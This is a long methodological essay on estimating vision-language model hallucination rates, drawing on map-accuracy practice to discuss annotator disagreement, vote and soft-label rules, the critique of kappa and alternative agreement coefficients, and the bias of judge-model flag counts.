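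The correction worked better for misplaced sample points, which make validators compare the map with the wrong spot. Shifts of up to one pixel lowered the apparent accuracy of the best map by 7.6 points, and the correction reduced this bias to about 0.3 points. Positioning errors are unrelated to which land a program tends to misclassify, so it is safe to assume that the two kinds of error are independent. COCO's annotators, by contrast, made many of their mistakes on objects that are hard to see or easy to confuse.

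The subset also has to include both "yes" and "no" labels. A random sample of 100 of POPE's "yes" labels would contain about nine errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 6 percentage points. 100 "no" labels sampled from POPE's random version would most likely contain no errors.

Foody also describes latent class analysis, a correction that needs no trusted labels. It infers the accuracy of several imperfect classifiers from the pattern of their answers on the same cases. It can allow for correlated errors, but only if the analyst builds the correlation into the model. If the analyst assumes the errors are independent and every classifier mistakes parsley for broccoli, their agreement will look like evidence of broccoli.

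## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Even careful relabelling left 13.8% of POPE's "yes" questions ambiguous. People give different labels to the same case for three main reasons, each with its own remedy:

| Cause | In a photograph | On a map | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | An annotator overlooks a fork beside the plate | An interpreter clicks on the wrong class | A second look |
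| An unclear definition | Is a teddy bear a bear? | Is grassland with scattered trees a forest? | A written rule |
| An image that doesn't settle the matter | A distant animal could be a dog or a wolf | Haze hides the crop | A better image, or a record of the doubt |

Adding annotators mainly helps with accidental errors. If a hundred people label the teddy bear, their labels show how people use the word "bear", but the evaluator still has to choose a definition.

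### Disagreement among map interpreters

In a 2004 study by Powell and colleagues, five trained interpreters labelled 790 pixels in the Brazilian Amazon. They disagreed on about 30% of cases, according to Tyukavina and colleagues. *Quality control and assessment of interpreter consistency* (Pengra, Stehman and colleagues, 2019) reports that pairs of these interpreters agreed 86% of the time on average. Both figures can be right, because when one interpreter out of five dissents, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. If 30% of the pixels had a single dissenter, pairs would disagree 12% of the time. If a few of those pixels were split more evenly, the rate would rise to the 14% implied by 86% agreement.

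Pengra and colleagues measured how often interpreters agreed in a US government program that maps land cover every year. A second interpreter independently labelled a random subsample of nearly 3,000 pixels for each year from 1984 to 2016. The two interpreters agreed 88% of the time overall and 94% of the time on water, but only 46% of the time on disturbed land, such as a freshly cleared forest. The overall figure is high because most land belongs to the common classes, which are easier to label.

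Agreement stayed about the same over the twelve months of work, although the interpreters gained experience. It was higher for the years after 2000, which had more and sharper images. This suggests that poor images caused much of the disagreement, and that practice does little to reduce it.

### Three annotators per answer

The largest body of evidence on hallucination labels comes from SHEEP, the dataset behind the SHROOM-Visions contest. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators marked the hallucinated parts of each answer. The researchers left disagreements unresolved and published the share of annotators who marked each character of an answer. The contest treats this share as a probability.

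Five VLMs generated 18,400 of the answers. The researchers picked half of these at random and half with the help of a judge model, which was used to find different types of hallucination. People wrote the other 1,600 answers, or corrected machine translations of them, and put a deliberate mistake in each.

The instructions to annotators cover claims that the image can neither confirm nor rule out. If an answer confidently places an ordinary tropical beach in Thailand, "Thailand" counts as a hallucination, because nothing in the image supports it. Map validators can't use this rule, because they have to label what is actually on the ground. A pixel has a real land cover even when no image shows it, so an interpreter with a poor image doesn't know the right label.

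Even with this rule, annotators can still disagree about how much outside knowledge they may use. The instructions allow "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. But *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), by one of the competing teams, reports that annotators marked some correct guesses about a photograph's location as hallucinations.

Mickus and colleagues report how well annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any hallucination at all. Their coefficient is 0 if annotators agree as often as coin tosses would and 1 if they always agree. With three annotators and two options, every split is two against one, so the coefficient also determines how many answers had a dissenter:

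| Answers | Coefficient | Pairs of annotators who agree | Answers with a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 71% | 44% |
| Judge-selected | 0.46 | 73% | 41% |
| Human-written | 0.57 | 79% | 32% |

Mickus and colleagues count the higher agreement on human-written answers as an advantage. It is useful for testing detectors, but it comes partly from their guidelines, which told writers to make mistakes that an annotator could discover from the image. Models' mistakes aren't restricted in this way. In the contest, detectors also didn't always rank in the same order on human-written answers as on random ones. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, depending on the language and the metric.

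Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answer. With human-written answers excluded, the agreement coefficient was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen3-VL, so annotators disagreed on about 38% of Gemma's answers and 53% of Qwen's. Any rule for settling disagreements therefore affects Qwen's hallucination rate more than Gemma's.

### Disagreement about single characters

Annotators agree much less about where a hallucination begins and ends. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that 80% to 86% of the marked characters were marked by only one of the three annotators. In one French example, a model describes a black sheep as grazing with its head down. All three annotators found a hallucination in the answer, but one marked 90 characters, another 111, and the third all 168. The instructions ask for the fewest characters that would need to change, so the annotator who marked the entire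 answer probably made a mistake. Other disagreements are the fault of the definition. For example, when a model misidentifies an object and then describes it correctly, annotators differ over whether to mark the description too.

This disagreement affects the contest's scores. Vázquez and colleagues report that the best systems averaged 0.51 on the overlap score, where 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.58 on a correlation with the annotators' probabilities, and 0.46 when they also had to name the type of error. The overlap score counts a character as hallucinated if even one annotator marked it, so a detector that marked exactly the characters chosen by a majority would find only 14% to 20% of its targets. The low scores may be due as much to annotator disagreement as to detector errors.

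The teams' ranking is also uncertain. Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test answers and compared each team with the one ranked just below it. On the score that includes error types, the runner-up beat the winner in 35% of the resamples for Chinese and French, 45% for English and 47% for Italian. The 95% interval for the English winner's rank ran from 1st to 10th.

These figures probably exaggerate the uncertainty from the choice of answers. A baseline that marks nothing gets full credit for clean answers and none for the others, so its English overlap score of 15.5% is the share of the 1,201 answers that are clean. The 95% interval for such a share runs from about 13.5% to 17.6%, but the published interval runs from 7% to 25%, which is about what 60 answers would give. If the resamples were that small, then with the full test set the chance of the top two systems in Chinese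 swapping places would be nearer 5% than 35%. But every resample used the same annotators' labels, so the intervals leave out the variation between annotators.

### What a majority vote can hide

In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to label hallucinations by position and by type, from a list of twelve. They then asked three annotators whether the labels on 100 random samples were correct. The annotators upheld 80%, 80% and 76% of them, and a majority upheld 86%. Jin and colleagues take the 86% as confirmation that the labels are high quality.

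The paper also gives the agreement between each pair of annotators (76%, 74% and 66%), which is enough to work out how the votes fell:

| Annotators who upheld the labels | Samples |
|---|---|
| All three | 54 |
| Two | 32 |
| One | 10 |
| None | 4 |

The labels count as right for 54% of the samples if one objection is enough to reject them, and for 96% if one supporter is enough to keep them. A majority vote upholds more labels than any single annotator did, but this would be expected even from random votes. If three people upheld labels at random, at the same rates as these annotators, a majority would uphold about 88% of the labels. The pair that agreed on 66% of the samples agreed no more often than two such random voters would.

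Jin and colleagues report that annotators usually agreed on whether a passage was hallucinated but sometimes disagreed on the type, such as whether an error was a wrong number or a wrong calculation. When annotators disagree on the type, the definitions need revising, and settling the label by vote only hides the problem.

### Votes, discussion and soft labels

A majority vote works best against independent slips. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, and three annotators each label 90% of the hallucinated answers and 90% of the clean ones correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the votes fall like this:

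| Annotators who see a hallucination | Answers | Really hallucinated | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 74 | 73 | 99% |
| Two | 49 | 24 | 50% |
| One | 221 | 3 | 1% |
| None | 656 | 0 | 0% |

A majority vote gives a hallucination rate of 12.2%, fairly close to the true 10%. Soft labels, which record the share of annotators who saw a hallucination in each answer, do worse here, averaging 18%. This is because each of the 221 answers that only one annotator flagged counts as one-third hallucinated, although nearly all of those flags are mistakes.

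In a large enough sample, latent class analysis would recover the 10% from these votes and assign the chances in the last column, so an answer with two votes out of three would count as a toss-up. But it assumes that every answer has a true label, which annotators sometimes miss. For the teddy bear, it would treat one of two reasonable definitions as a mistake.

None of these methods can correct mistakes that all the annotators share. McRoberts, Stehman and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators*, studied majority labels for a forest map of a Minnesota county. They found that the bias was larger when interpreters were fewer or less accurate, and when their errors were more correlated. They expect some correlation in practice, because interpreters usually look at the same images.

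Many map validators prefer discussion. The interpreters first label every case independently, then discuss the cases they disagree on until they reach a consensus. This catches slips, and it also exposes unclear definitions, because the interpreters have to explain their choices. It takes more time than a vote, and a confident colleague may talk the others out of a correct label. The final labels also look unanimous, so the original ones are worth keeping.

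Tyukavina and colleagues suggest recording a second choice or a confidence flag for each case. In the reference data for the US national land-cover map, for example, each of the 8,360 plots has a "most likely" and a "could be" label for every year (MRLC, *NLCD Reference & Validation*).

These methods can also be combined. Discussion can first remove the slips and settle the definitions, and soft labels can then record whatever doubt remains. A label of one third would then mean that the image is ambiguous, whereas in the table it nearly always meant that someone had made a mistake.

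### Annotators and the margin of error

A different group of annotators would have given a somewhat different rate, and the usual standard error ignores this. McRoberts and colleagues found that leaving out interpreter error made standard errors too small by a factor of up to 2.3. Their remedy is a simulation:

1. For each sampled place, the computer draws a true class, using the map's known accuracy.
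2. It then draws a label from each interpreter, using that interpreter's accuracy and the correlation between interpreters.
3. It repeats the process many times, so that the spread of the resulting estimates reflects both the choice of places and the interpreters' errors.

This method needs every interpreter to label the whole sample. Tyukavina and colleagues describe two methods that need less labeling. In the first, published by Stehman and colleagues in 2022, only a random subsample gets labels from several interpreters. In the second, published by Xing and Stehman in 2024, the researchers divide the sample into separate parts and give each part to one interpreter.

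The second method works because random parts of the same sample should have similar rates. If the annotators' rates differ by more than chance would explain, the annotators must be applying different standards. In its simplest form, with J annotators who have equal shares, the standard error is

SE = √(Σ (p_j − p̄)² / (J × (J − 1)))

where p_j is the rate that annotator j finds and p̄ is the average. Suppose five annotators label 200 answers each and find hallucination rates of 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. The average is 10%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The usual formula for 1,000 answers gives 0.95. The margin of error widens even more, from 1.9 points to 3.9, because five annotators are too few to measure their own variation well. With the same five people, no number of extra answers would bring the standard error below about 1 point.

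### Keeping or dropping disputed cases

Neuhaus and Hein dropped the ambiguous questions when they built RePOPE, but Tyukavina and colleagues advise map validators to keep cases with low-confidence labels in the analysis. They also warn against using second-choice labels just to make the map agree with the reference data more often.

The case for dropping questions that annotators disagree on is that a model can't be right or wrong when a question has no right answer, so its score on such questions is mostly noise. This makes sense for a yes/no test, because the evaluator chose the questions and removing one removes it for every model.

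The argument for keeping disputed cases is that they belong to the target population, since users will send blurred photographs too. Dropping them can also make the system under test look more accurate. Pengra and colleagues describe a 1999 map assessment in which three experts labelled each pixel, and the map counted as right if at least two of them agreed with it. When the map was wrong and the experts also disagreed among themselves, the assessors removed the pixel, which eliminated about half of the map's errors. If such a map were right on 700 of 1,000 pixels, removing half of its 300 errors would raise its measured accuracy from 70% to 82%.

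Free-form answers carry a similar risk because each model writes its own claims. If disputed claims were removed, a model that makes many debatable claims would lose more of them than a model that makes plain ones. When measuring a hallucination rate, it is better to keep the disputed answers and show how much they affect the rate.

For example, suppose that annotators check 1,000 answers from model A. They all see a hallucination in 60 answers and disagree about another 80, of which 30 have two votes out of three and 50 have one. For model B, 90 answers are clear hallucinations and 20 are disputed, half with two votes and half with one. The rates depend on the rule:

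| Rule for disputed answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as clean | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Drop them | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| Majority vote | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Soft labels | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Count them as hallucinations | 14.0% | 11.0% |

Dropping the disputed answers is not neutral, because it gives almost the same rate as calling them all clean. A reader who sees only the 6.5% would not know that annotators disagreed about more answers than they unanimously called hallucinations. The reader could not tell this from overall agreement either, because the annotators are unanimous on 92% of model A's answers.

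The first and last rows are bounds. If the unanimous labels are right, model A's rate in this sample is between 6% and 14% and model B's is between 9% and 11%, however the disputes are resolved. These ranges overlap, so the labels alone don't show which model hallucinates less. Sampling error widens model A's range to about 4.5% to 16%. For the random answers in SHEEP, the same bounds would be 44 points apart.

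Evaluators can narrow the range by finding out why annotators disagreed. Suppose a second look shows that 50 of model A's 80 disputes came from annotator mistakes, and that 15 of those 50 answers contain a hallucination while 35 don't. The range then shrinks to between 7.5% and 10.5%. A written definition might settle some of the remaining 30 cases, and the range would still include the rest because they are uncertain.

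## Why did remote sensing give up kappa, and should hallucination research follow?

Two annotators who agree on 92% of answers may both have looked carefully, or they may both have marked nearly everything as clean. Kappa, a coefficient that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is supposed to tell these cases apart. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

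κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

To calculate p_e, Cohen imagined two raters who assign labels independently, each at their usual rate. If both call 6% of answers hallucinated, they will agree by chance on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.7% of them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below that level.

Here are two sets of 100 answers on which the raters agree equally often:

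| | Hallucinations rare | Hallucinations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "hallucinated" | 2 | 46 |
| Both say "clean" | 90 | 46 |
| Only the first says "hallucinated" | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says "hallucinated" | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Feinstein and Cicchetti called this pattern a paradox in 1990 because agreement is high but kappa is low. It looks less odd if we consider only the answers that at least one rater flagged. In the first set, there were ten such answers, and the raters agreed on two of them. In the second set, there were 54, and they agreed on 46.

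### From adoption to rejection

Map validators took up kappa in the early 1980s because overall accuracy has an obvious fault. If 5% of the land has changed, a map that shows no change anywhere is 95% accurate. Such a map has a kappa of 0, so kappa seemed to solve the problem. *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient in the assessment and comparison* (Foody, 2020) reports that one of the early papers, by Congalton and Mead in 1983, used kappa to compare human interpreters with each other. Validators soon applied it to maps as well, and popular image-processing software began to calculate it automatically.

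Objections followed within a decade. Foody (1992), in *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment*, argued that kappa overestimates chance agreement. For a classification with 76.6% accuracy, kappa was 0.60, while two coefficients that define chance agreement differently were about 0.69. Robert Gilmore Pontius, a geographer at Clark University, had derived kappa independently in the 1990s, and Pontius (2000) still listed its "desirable properties". But Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, told the field to stop using it and report two simpler numbers instead.

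Many researchers kept using kappa. Foody cites a review that found it in half of the relevant papers published after *Death to Kappa*, and suspects that some people feel obliged to report it. In the 2025 CEOS protocol, Tyukavina and colleagues write that the use of kappa is "strongly discouraged".

### The case against kappa as a measure of accuracy

The first complaint about kappa is that accuracy needs no correction for chance. A label on a map is right or wrong, and someone who uses the map to find a forest doesn't care whether the program guessed. Foody suggests accepting lucky guesses as a benefit. Cohen's model of chance also fits maps badly, because it treats the reference labels as the work of a second guesser, although they are supposed to represent the truth.

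Kappa is also largely redundant, since it tends to rise and fall with overall accuracy. On POPE, this is exact. Half of its correct answers are "yes", so p_e is 50% however often a model says "yes", and the formula reduces to

κ = 2 × accuracy − 1

LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy of 83.1% on the adversarial questions corresponds to a kappa of 0.66. On POPE, kappa and accuracy would always rank models in the same order.

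Finally, kappa depends on prevalence, the share of cases that belong to the class. Foody works through four confusion matrices in which the classifier is right on 90% of each class and only the prevalence differs:

| Prevalence | Overall accuracy | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 0.14 |

The second and third complaints are compatible because they apply to different comparisons. When several maps of one region are checked against the same reference labels, prevalence is fixed, so kappa follows accuracy and adds little to it. Between regions, or between benchmarks with different shares of hallucinated answers, kappa can vary widely while accuracy stays the same, and the variation may only reflect the difference in prevalence. In Foody's most extreme example, two classifications that are both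 95% accurate have kappas of −0.026 and 0.900.

### What the defenders say

Foody lists seven arguments that supporters have made for kappa. One, which he traces in part to a textbook by Russell Congalton and Kass Green, is that kappa has a known standard error, so validators can test whether two maps really differ. But overall accuracy, precision and recall have standard errors too. Another is that kappa can be calculated for a single class, but so can precision and recall. Supporters also say that kappa takes the whole confusion matrix into account, but its formula uses only the diagonal and the row and column totals. With three or more classes, errors can move between off-diagonal cells without changing kappa, as long as those totals stay the same.

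Another argument for kappa is that there are published scales for interpreting it, but the divisions in the best-known scale are arbitrary, as its creators, Landis and Koch (1977), admitted. They call values up to 0.20 "slight", then "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" in steps of 0.20, and "almost perfect" above 0.80. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, object to any such threshold and call the idea that results can be acceptable or not "inherently unscientific". Their objection goes too far for a safety test, where somebody has to decide whether to release a system, but the threshold should be based on the harm that errors would do.

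Kappa has a better defence than most of these. When a class becomes rarer, a classifier with the same error rates becomes less useful for finding it. In the last row of the table, only 8% of the cases that the classifier assigns to the rare class belong there. One of Foody's own examples has the same problem. Its accuracy is 95% overall and in each class, and Foody considers it unfair that its kappa of about 0.6 counts as only "moderate". But the classifier assigned 87 cases to the rare class and was wrong about 47 of them, so even "moderate" might be too high a rating for someone who had to act on those 87 cases.

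Even so, this doesn't justify using kappa to measure accuracy, because precision would have shown the problem directly. A user can also learn from a precision of 46% how likely a flag is to be correct, whereas many different combinations of errors could produce a kappa of 0.6. Benchmarks that score a system against reference labels can therefore drop kappa, as long as they report precision and recall, or the full confusion matrix.

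### Quantity and allocation disagreement

Pontius and Millones's two numbers split the errors by their effect on the totals. Quantity disagreement is the part that makes the map show too much of one class and too little of another. Allocation disagreement is the remaining error, which puts classes in the wrong places but cancels out in the totals.

Suppose validators check 100 pixels:

| | Reference: forest | Reference: crops | Reference: water | Map total |
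|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Map: forest** | 40 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| **Map: crops** | 2 | 30 | 3 | 35 |
| **Map: water** | 0 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| **Reference total** | 42 | 40 | 18 | 100 |

The map is wrong on 15 pixels. It shows 6 too many pixels of forest, 5 too few of crops and 1 too few of water. These differences add up to 12, and since every surplus in one class is a shortage in another, one divides by two:

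quantity disagreement = ½ × Σ |map total − reference total| = ½ × (6 + 5 + 1) = 6

allocation disagreement = total disagreement − quantity disagreement = 15 − 6 = 9

Someone who wants to know how much forest a country has cares only about the surplus of 6 forest pixels, while a ranger who has to drive to the forest cares about all 10 errors that involve forest. Neither of them can get the number they need from this matrix's kappa of 0.76.

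With two classes, quantity disagreement is the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, as a share of all cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B had 182 false positives and 326 false negatives on POPE's 3,000 adversarial questions. It therefore said "yes" 144 fewer times than it should have, which is a quantity disagreement of 4.8%. The other 364 errors give an allocation disagreement of 12.1%.

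For hallucination, however, this split has a serious gap because it ignores the direction of the errors. A model with 326 false positives and 182 false negatives would get the same two numbers as LLaVA, although it would hallucinate on 21.7% of the questions about absent objects and LLaVA did so on only 12.1%. A mapmaker might not mind much which way crops and forest were confused, but a hallucination test is meant to detect false yeses, so the false-yes rate is still necessary.

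### Two annotators instead of a system and the truth

Kappa may still be useful for comparing annotators. An evaluator scoring a system treats the reference labels as the truth and counts each agreement as a success. But when two fallible people label the same answers, neither set of labels can be treated as the truth, and their agreement matters only as evidence that both are responding to the same thing in the image. Agreement they would have reached without looking at the image doesn't provide that evidence, so correcting for chance makes sense here. Foody, despite his objections to kappa, still allows it for measuring agreement among interpreters.

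A medical benchmark in Bangla shows why kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two raters checked question-and-answer pairs for *BanTMedQA* (2026). Each approved 95.0% of the pairs, and they agreed on 90.4%. Two people who approved 95% at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is −0.011. The raters may still have been careful, because nearly all the pairs may have been good and the few rejections may have been slips, but their agreement isn't evidence that they were. *BanTMedQA* doesn't claim high agreement beyond chance. The benchmark keeps only the pairs that both raters approved, which removes some doubtful pairs but wouldn't help if the raters approved pairs without reading them.

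The objection that kappa is redundant also mostly doesn't apply to annotators. Their percent agreement and kappa can differ widely, as the first table showed, and the difference is informative.

The objection about prevalence, on the other hand, applies in full. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of hallucinated answers and 90% of clean ones correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of answers whatever the prevalence, but their kappa is 0.64 if half of the answers are hallucinated and 0.25 if 5% are. Somebody comparing the two values might wrongly conclude that the annotators were less skilled in the second case. Their labels are still worse for picking out hallucinations in that case, because about two thirds of the answers each annotator flags are clean. Kappa describes how well the labels separate the cases in a particular sample, and it can't be carried over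 to another sample or used to grade the annotators.

Cohen's model of chance is also doubtful for human annotators, who don't usually guess at random. Some answers are so clear that nobody needs to guess. The scales for interpreting kappa are as arbitrary here as they are for maps. Yet *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that kappas above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable and that those above 0.8 indicate strong agreement, without mentioning prevalence in that passage.

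### When a low kappa is a warning

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used a language model to label the records of AI agents working on scientific problems. The model marked each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and marked the links between steps. Three experts checked a sample of 25 records. On average, pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of wrong labels. They prefer another coefficient, PABAK, which was 0.853, and take it as confirmation that disagreements were rare.

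They are right that disagreements were rare. But the published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct how many step labels the experts rejected, and the counts are less comforting:

| Pair of experts | Labels both checked | Rejected by one only | Rejected by both | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 542 | 43 | 0 | 92.1% | −0.014 | 0.841 |
| First and third | 416 | 23 | 3 | 94.5% | 0.197 | 0.889 |
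| Second and third | 415 | 5 | 0 | 98.8% | −0.006 | 0.976 |

The first expert rejected 39 of the 542 labels in the top row and the second rejected 4, with none in common. So the model's error rate on steps is about 7% according to the first expert and less than 1% according to the second. The gap is larger on links, where one expert rejected 56 of 433 labels and the other rejected 1. PABAK does not reveal these gaps. It is highest for the second and third experts, although they never rejected the same label.

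Kappa is not a fair summary either. If the second expert's 4 rejections had all been among the first expert's 39, kappa would still have been only 0.175, because the first expert was so much stricter than the second. The first expert rejected all 3 of the labels that the third rejected, so their kappa of 0.197 was the highest possible given how many labels each rejected, yet it counts as "slight" on the scale of Landis and Koch. For this reason, *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic* (Flight and Julious, 2015) recommends considering the maximum attainable kappa beside the actual one.

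Quantity and allocation disagreement work better here than they did for POPE. Of the 43 disagreements between the first two experts, 35 are quantity disagreement, meaning one expert was stricter. A clearer rule about what counts as a wrong label would remedy this. The other 8 are weak evidence about whether the two experts notice the same errors, because the second expert rejected so few labels that the two could easily have no rejections in common by chance.

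In the second study, low kappas were the first sign that high agreement meant little. Three language models judged chatbots' medical answers in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). One question was whether an answer suggested laboratory tests or a specialist. The judges agreed on 96% to 98% of the answers, but their kappas were 0.000, 0.000 and 0.375. Nearly all the verdicts were "no", and Liu and colleagues conclude that the judges do not agree on which answers deserve a "yes".

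The kappa of 0.000 in both comparisons that involve Llama is what one would get if Llama never returned "yes". Its disagreements with the other two judges would then be their "yes" verdicts, 2.4% of the answers for Olmo and 3.8% for Qwen. Given these shares, the agreement between Olmo and Qwen implies that both returned "yes" for 1.2% of the answers, which reproduces their kappa of 0.375 exactly. Qwen therefore confirmed about half of Olmo's "yes" verdicts, far more than the 4% expected by chance. The two zeros mean that Llama contributed no information on this question, and they don't show that the judges' verdicts were random.

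Kappa is often exactly zero because one rater gave every case the same label. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 wherever one of the two human annotators had done this. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who agreed on all 14 cases, which the formula can't produce. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, unless both raters used a single score throughout, in which case the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. Readers who see a zero should check how often each rater used each label.

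### Other coefficients

Several alternatives avoid the low values that kappa gives for rare classes. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, assumes that chance agreement is 1/k, where k is the number of categories:

PABAK = (k × p_o − 1) / (k − 1)

For two categories this is 2 × p_o − 1, which, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out, depends only on the observed agreement. PABAK is then just the percent agreement on a different scale, so the 0.853 in the study of AI scientists adds no information to the 92.6%. The same is true of the SHEEP dataset's coefficient, which uses coin tosses as its baseline. With more categories, PABAK also depends on how many the researchers define. At 80% agreement it is 0.60 for two categories and 0.75 for five, even if the annotators never use three of the five.

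Gwet's AC1 starts from the idea that some cases are easy. Moss (2023) explains this with "textbook cases" in psychiatry, which a clinician can classify without much effort. Agreement on such cases isn't luck, so only the hard cases need a correction. For two categories, AC1 replaces Cohen's chance agreement in the kappa formula with

p_e = 2 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the average share of cases that the raters put in the class. This is largest when the classes are balanced and shrinks towards zero when one of them is rare. Cohen's p_e does the opposite. When both raters use the label equally often, the two chance terms add up to exactly 1.

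The Matthews correlation coefficient, common in machine learning, is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no labels. If a and d are the numbers of joint positives and joint negatives, and b and c are the disagreements, it is

MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The Matthews correlation coefficient equals kappa when both raters use the label equally often, and is close to it in many other cases. For LLaVA on POPE's adversarial questions, both are 0.66. The coefficient also falls as a class becomes rare, but more slowly than kappa. In Foody's four matrices, it falls from 0.80 to 0.26, while kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. It is undefined for a model that answers "yes" to everything, as MultiModal-GPT did on some versions of POPE.

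Agreement per class avoids a single summary. For the class "hallucinated" it is

2a / (2a + b + c)

which is the F1 score with one annotator in place of the system and the other in place of the truth. The figure for "clean" uses d instead of a.

The differences between these measures become clear if one adds a pair of annotators who never look at the images and flag 5% of answers at random:

| Measure | Rare hallucinations (2 joint flags) | Common hallucinations (46 joint flags) | Blind annotators |
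|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Agreement on "hallucinated" | 33% | 92% | 5% |
| Agreement on "clean" | 96% | 92% | 95% |

The blind annotators score higher on AC1 than the pair who agreed on 46 hallucinations, and only slightly lower on PABAK. The real raters of *BanTMedQA* had an AC1 of 0.894 and a PABAK of 0.808, almost the same as the blind pair in the table. Both coefficients avoid the paradox only by assuming that agreement on the common class is genuine, which is in doubt here.

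Researchers can easily miss this if they keep using Landis and Koch's scale, which was made for kappa. *RupeeBias* (2026) leaves out kappa because validators approved nearly all the translations they checked, then uses that scale to call its PABAK values "almost perfect". The blind annotators would get the same label. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two annotators judged whether 583 review comments had enough evidence, and agreed on 88% of them. On the same scale, this agreement is "slight" by kappa (0.12) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.86). A fixed cut-off for PABAK has similar problems. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) accepts a judge model as strongly validated at 0.70, which means 85% agreement on a yes/no question. If people flag 5% of the answers, a judge that flags none would agree with them on 95% and pass.

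The choice between kappa, PABAK and AC1 hardly matters when the classes are fairly balanced. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), about 61% of the newspaper articles belonged to one class, and the three coefficients were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76. A large gap between kappa and the other two mainly means that one class is rare, and then it is most useful to also report agreement for each class. "When one annotator flags an answer, the other flags it a third of the time" is also much easier to understand than a kappa of 0.29.

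Agreement per class has weaknesses of its own. It makes no allowance for chance, so two raters who each flag half of the answers at random will reach 50% on both classes. It is also unreliable when raters flag few answers. In the example with rare hallucinations, if the raters had agreed that two of their eight disputed answers were hallucinated, agreement on hallucinated answers would have risen from 33% to 57%.

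The lesson from maps is that hallucination studies can keep kappa as one measure of annotators' agreement, but should also report the four counts from which a reader can calculate any of these coefficients. With three annotators, this means four counts for each pair.

The sample that two people label also has to contain enough hallucinations. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, a random 100 will include about five, too few to show whether annotators recognise the same ones. Evaluators can add answers that a first check has flagged, but this raises the prevalence of hallucinations, which changes kappa. The two annotators who are right 90% of the time would have a kappa of 0.25 on the random sample and 0.64 on a sample in which half the answers are hallucinated. To describe agreement on ordinary answers, evaluators have to weight the four counts in each stratum by its share of the population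 before calculating any statistics.

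## Can a judge model estimate the rate?

Evaluators who use a judge model usually report the hallucination rate as the share of answers the judge flags. Some mapmakers estimate a country's forest loss in the same way, by counting the pixels their map labels as loss. Tyukavina and colleagues reject this method and want the area estimated from the reference sample.

A map's false detections and omissions rarely cancel out. In a hypothetical example from Olofsson and colleagues, a map shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation by pixel count. About 2,160 of those hectares were never deforested, and the map missed about 5,320 hectares elsewhere. The sample-based estimate is therefore 21,158 hectares, with a margin of error of 6,158 hectares, which is wide enough to include the pixel count. The pixel count has no sampling error because it covers the whole map, which makes it look more reliable than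 it is.

### The bias in counting flags

The formula for a map class with imperfect labels applies here too, because a judge flags some of the hallucinated answers and, by mistake, some of the clean ones:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that a judge flags 80% of hallucinated answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of clean ones (its specificity):

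| True hallucination rate | Flagged rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 35.0% |

The errors cancel only at a true rate of 20%. Below that, the judge's false flags outnumber its misses and the flagged rate is too high. Above it, the flagged rate is too low. Running the judge on a million answers would make the confidence interval very narrow but would not remove this bias.

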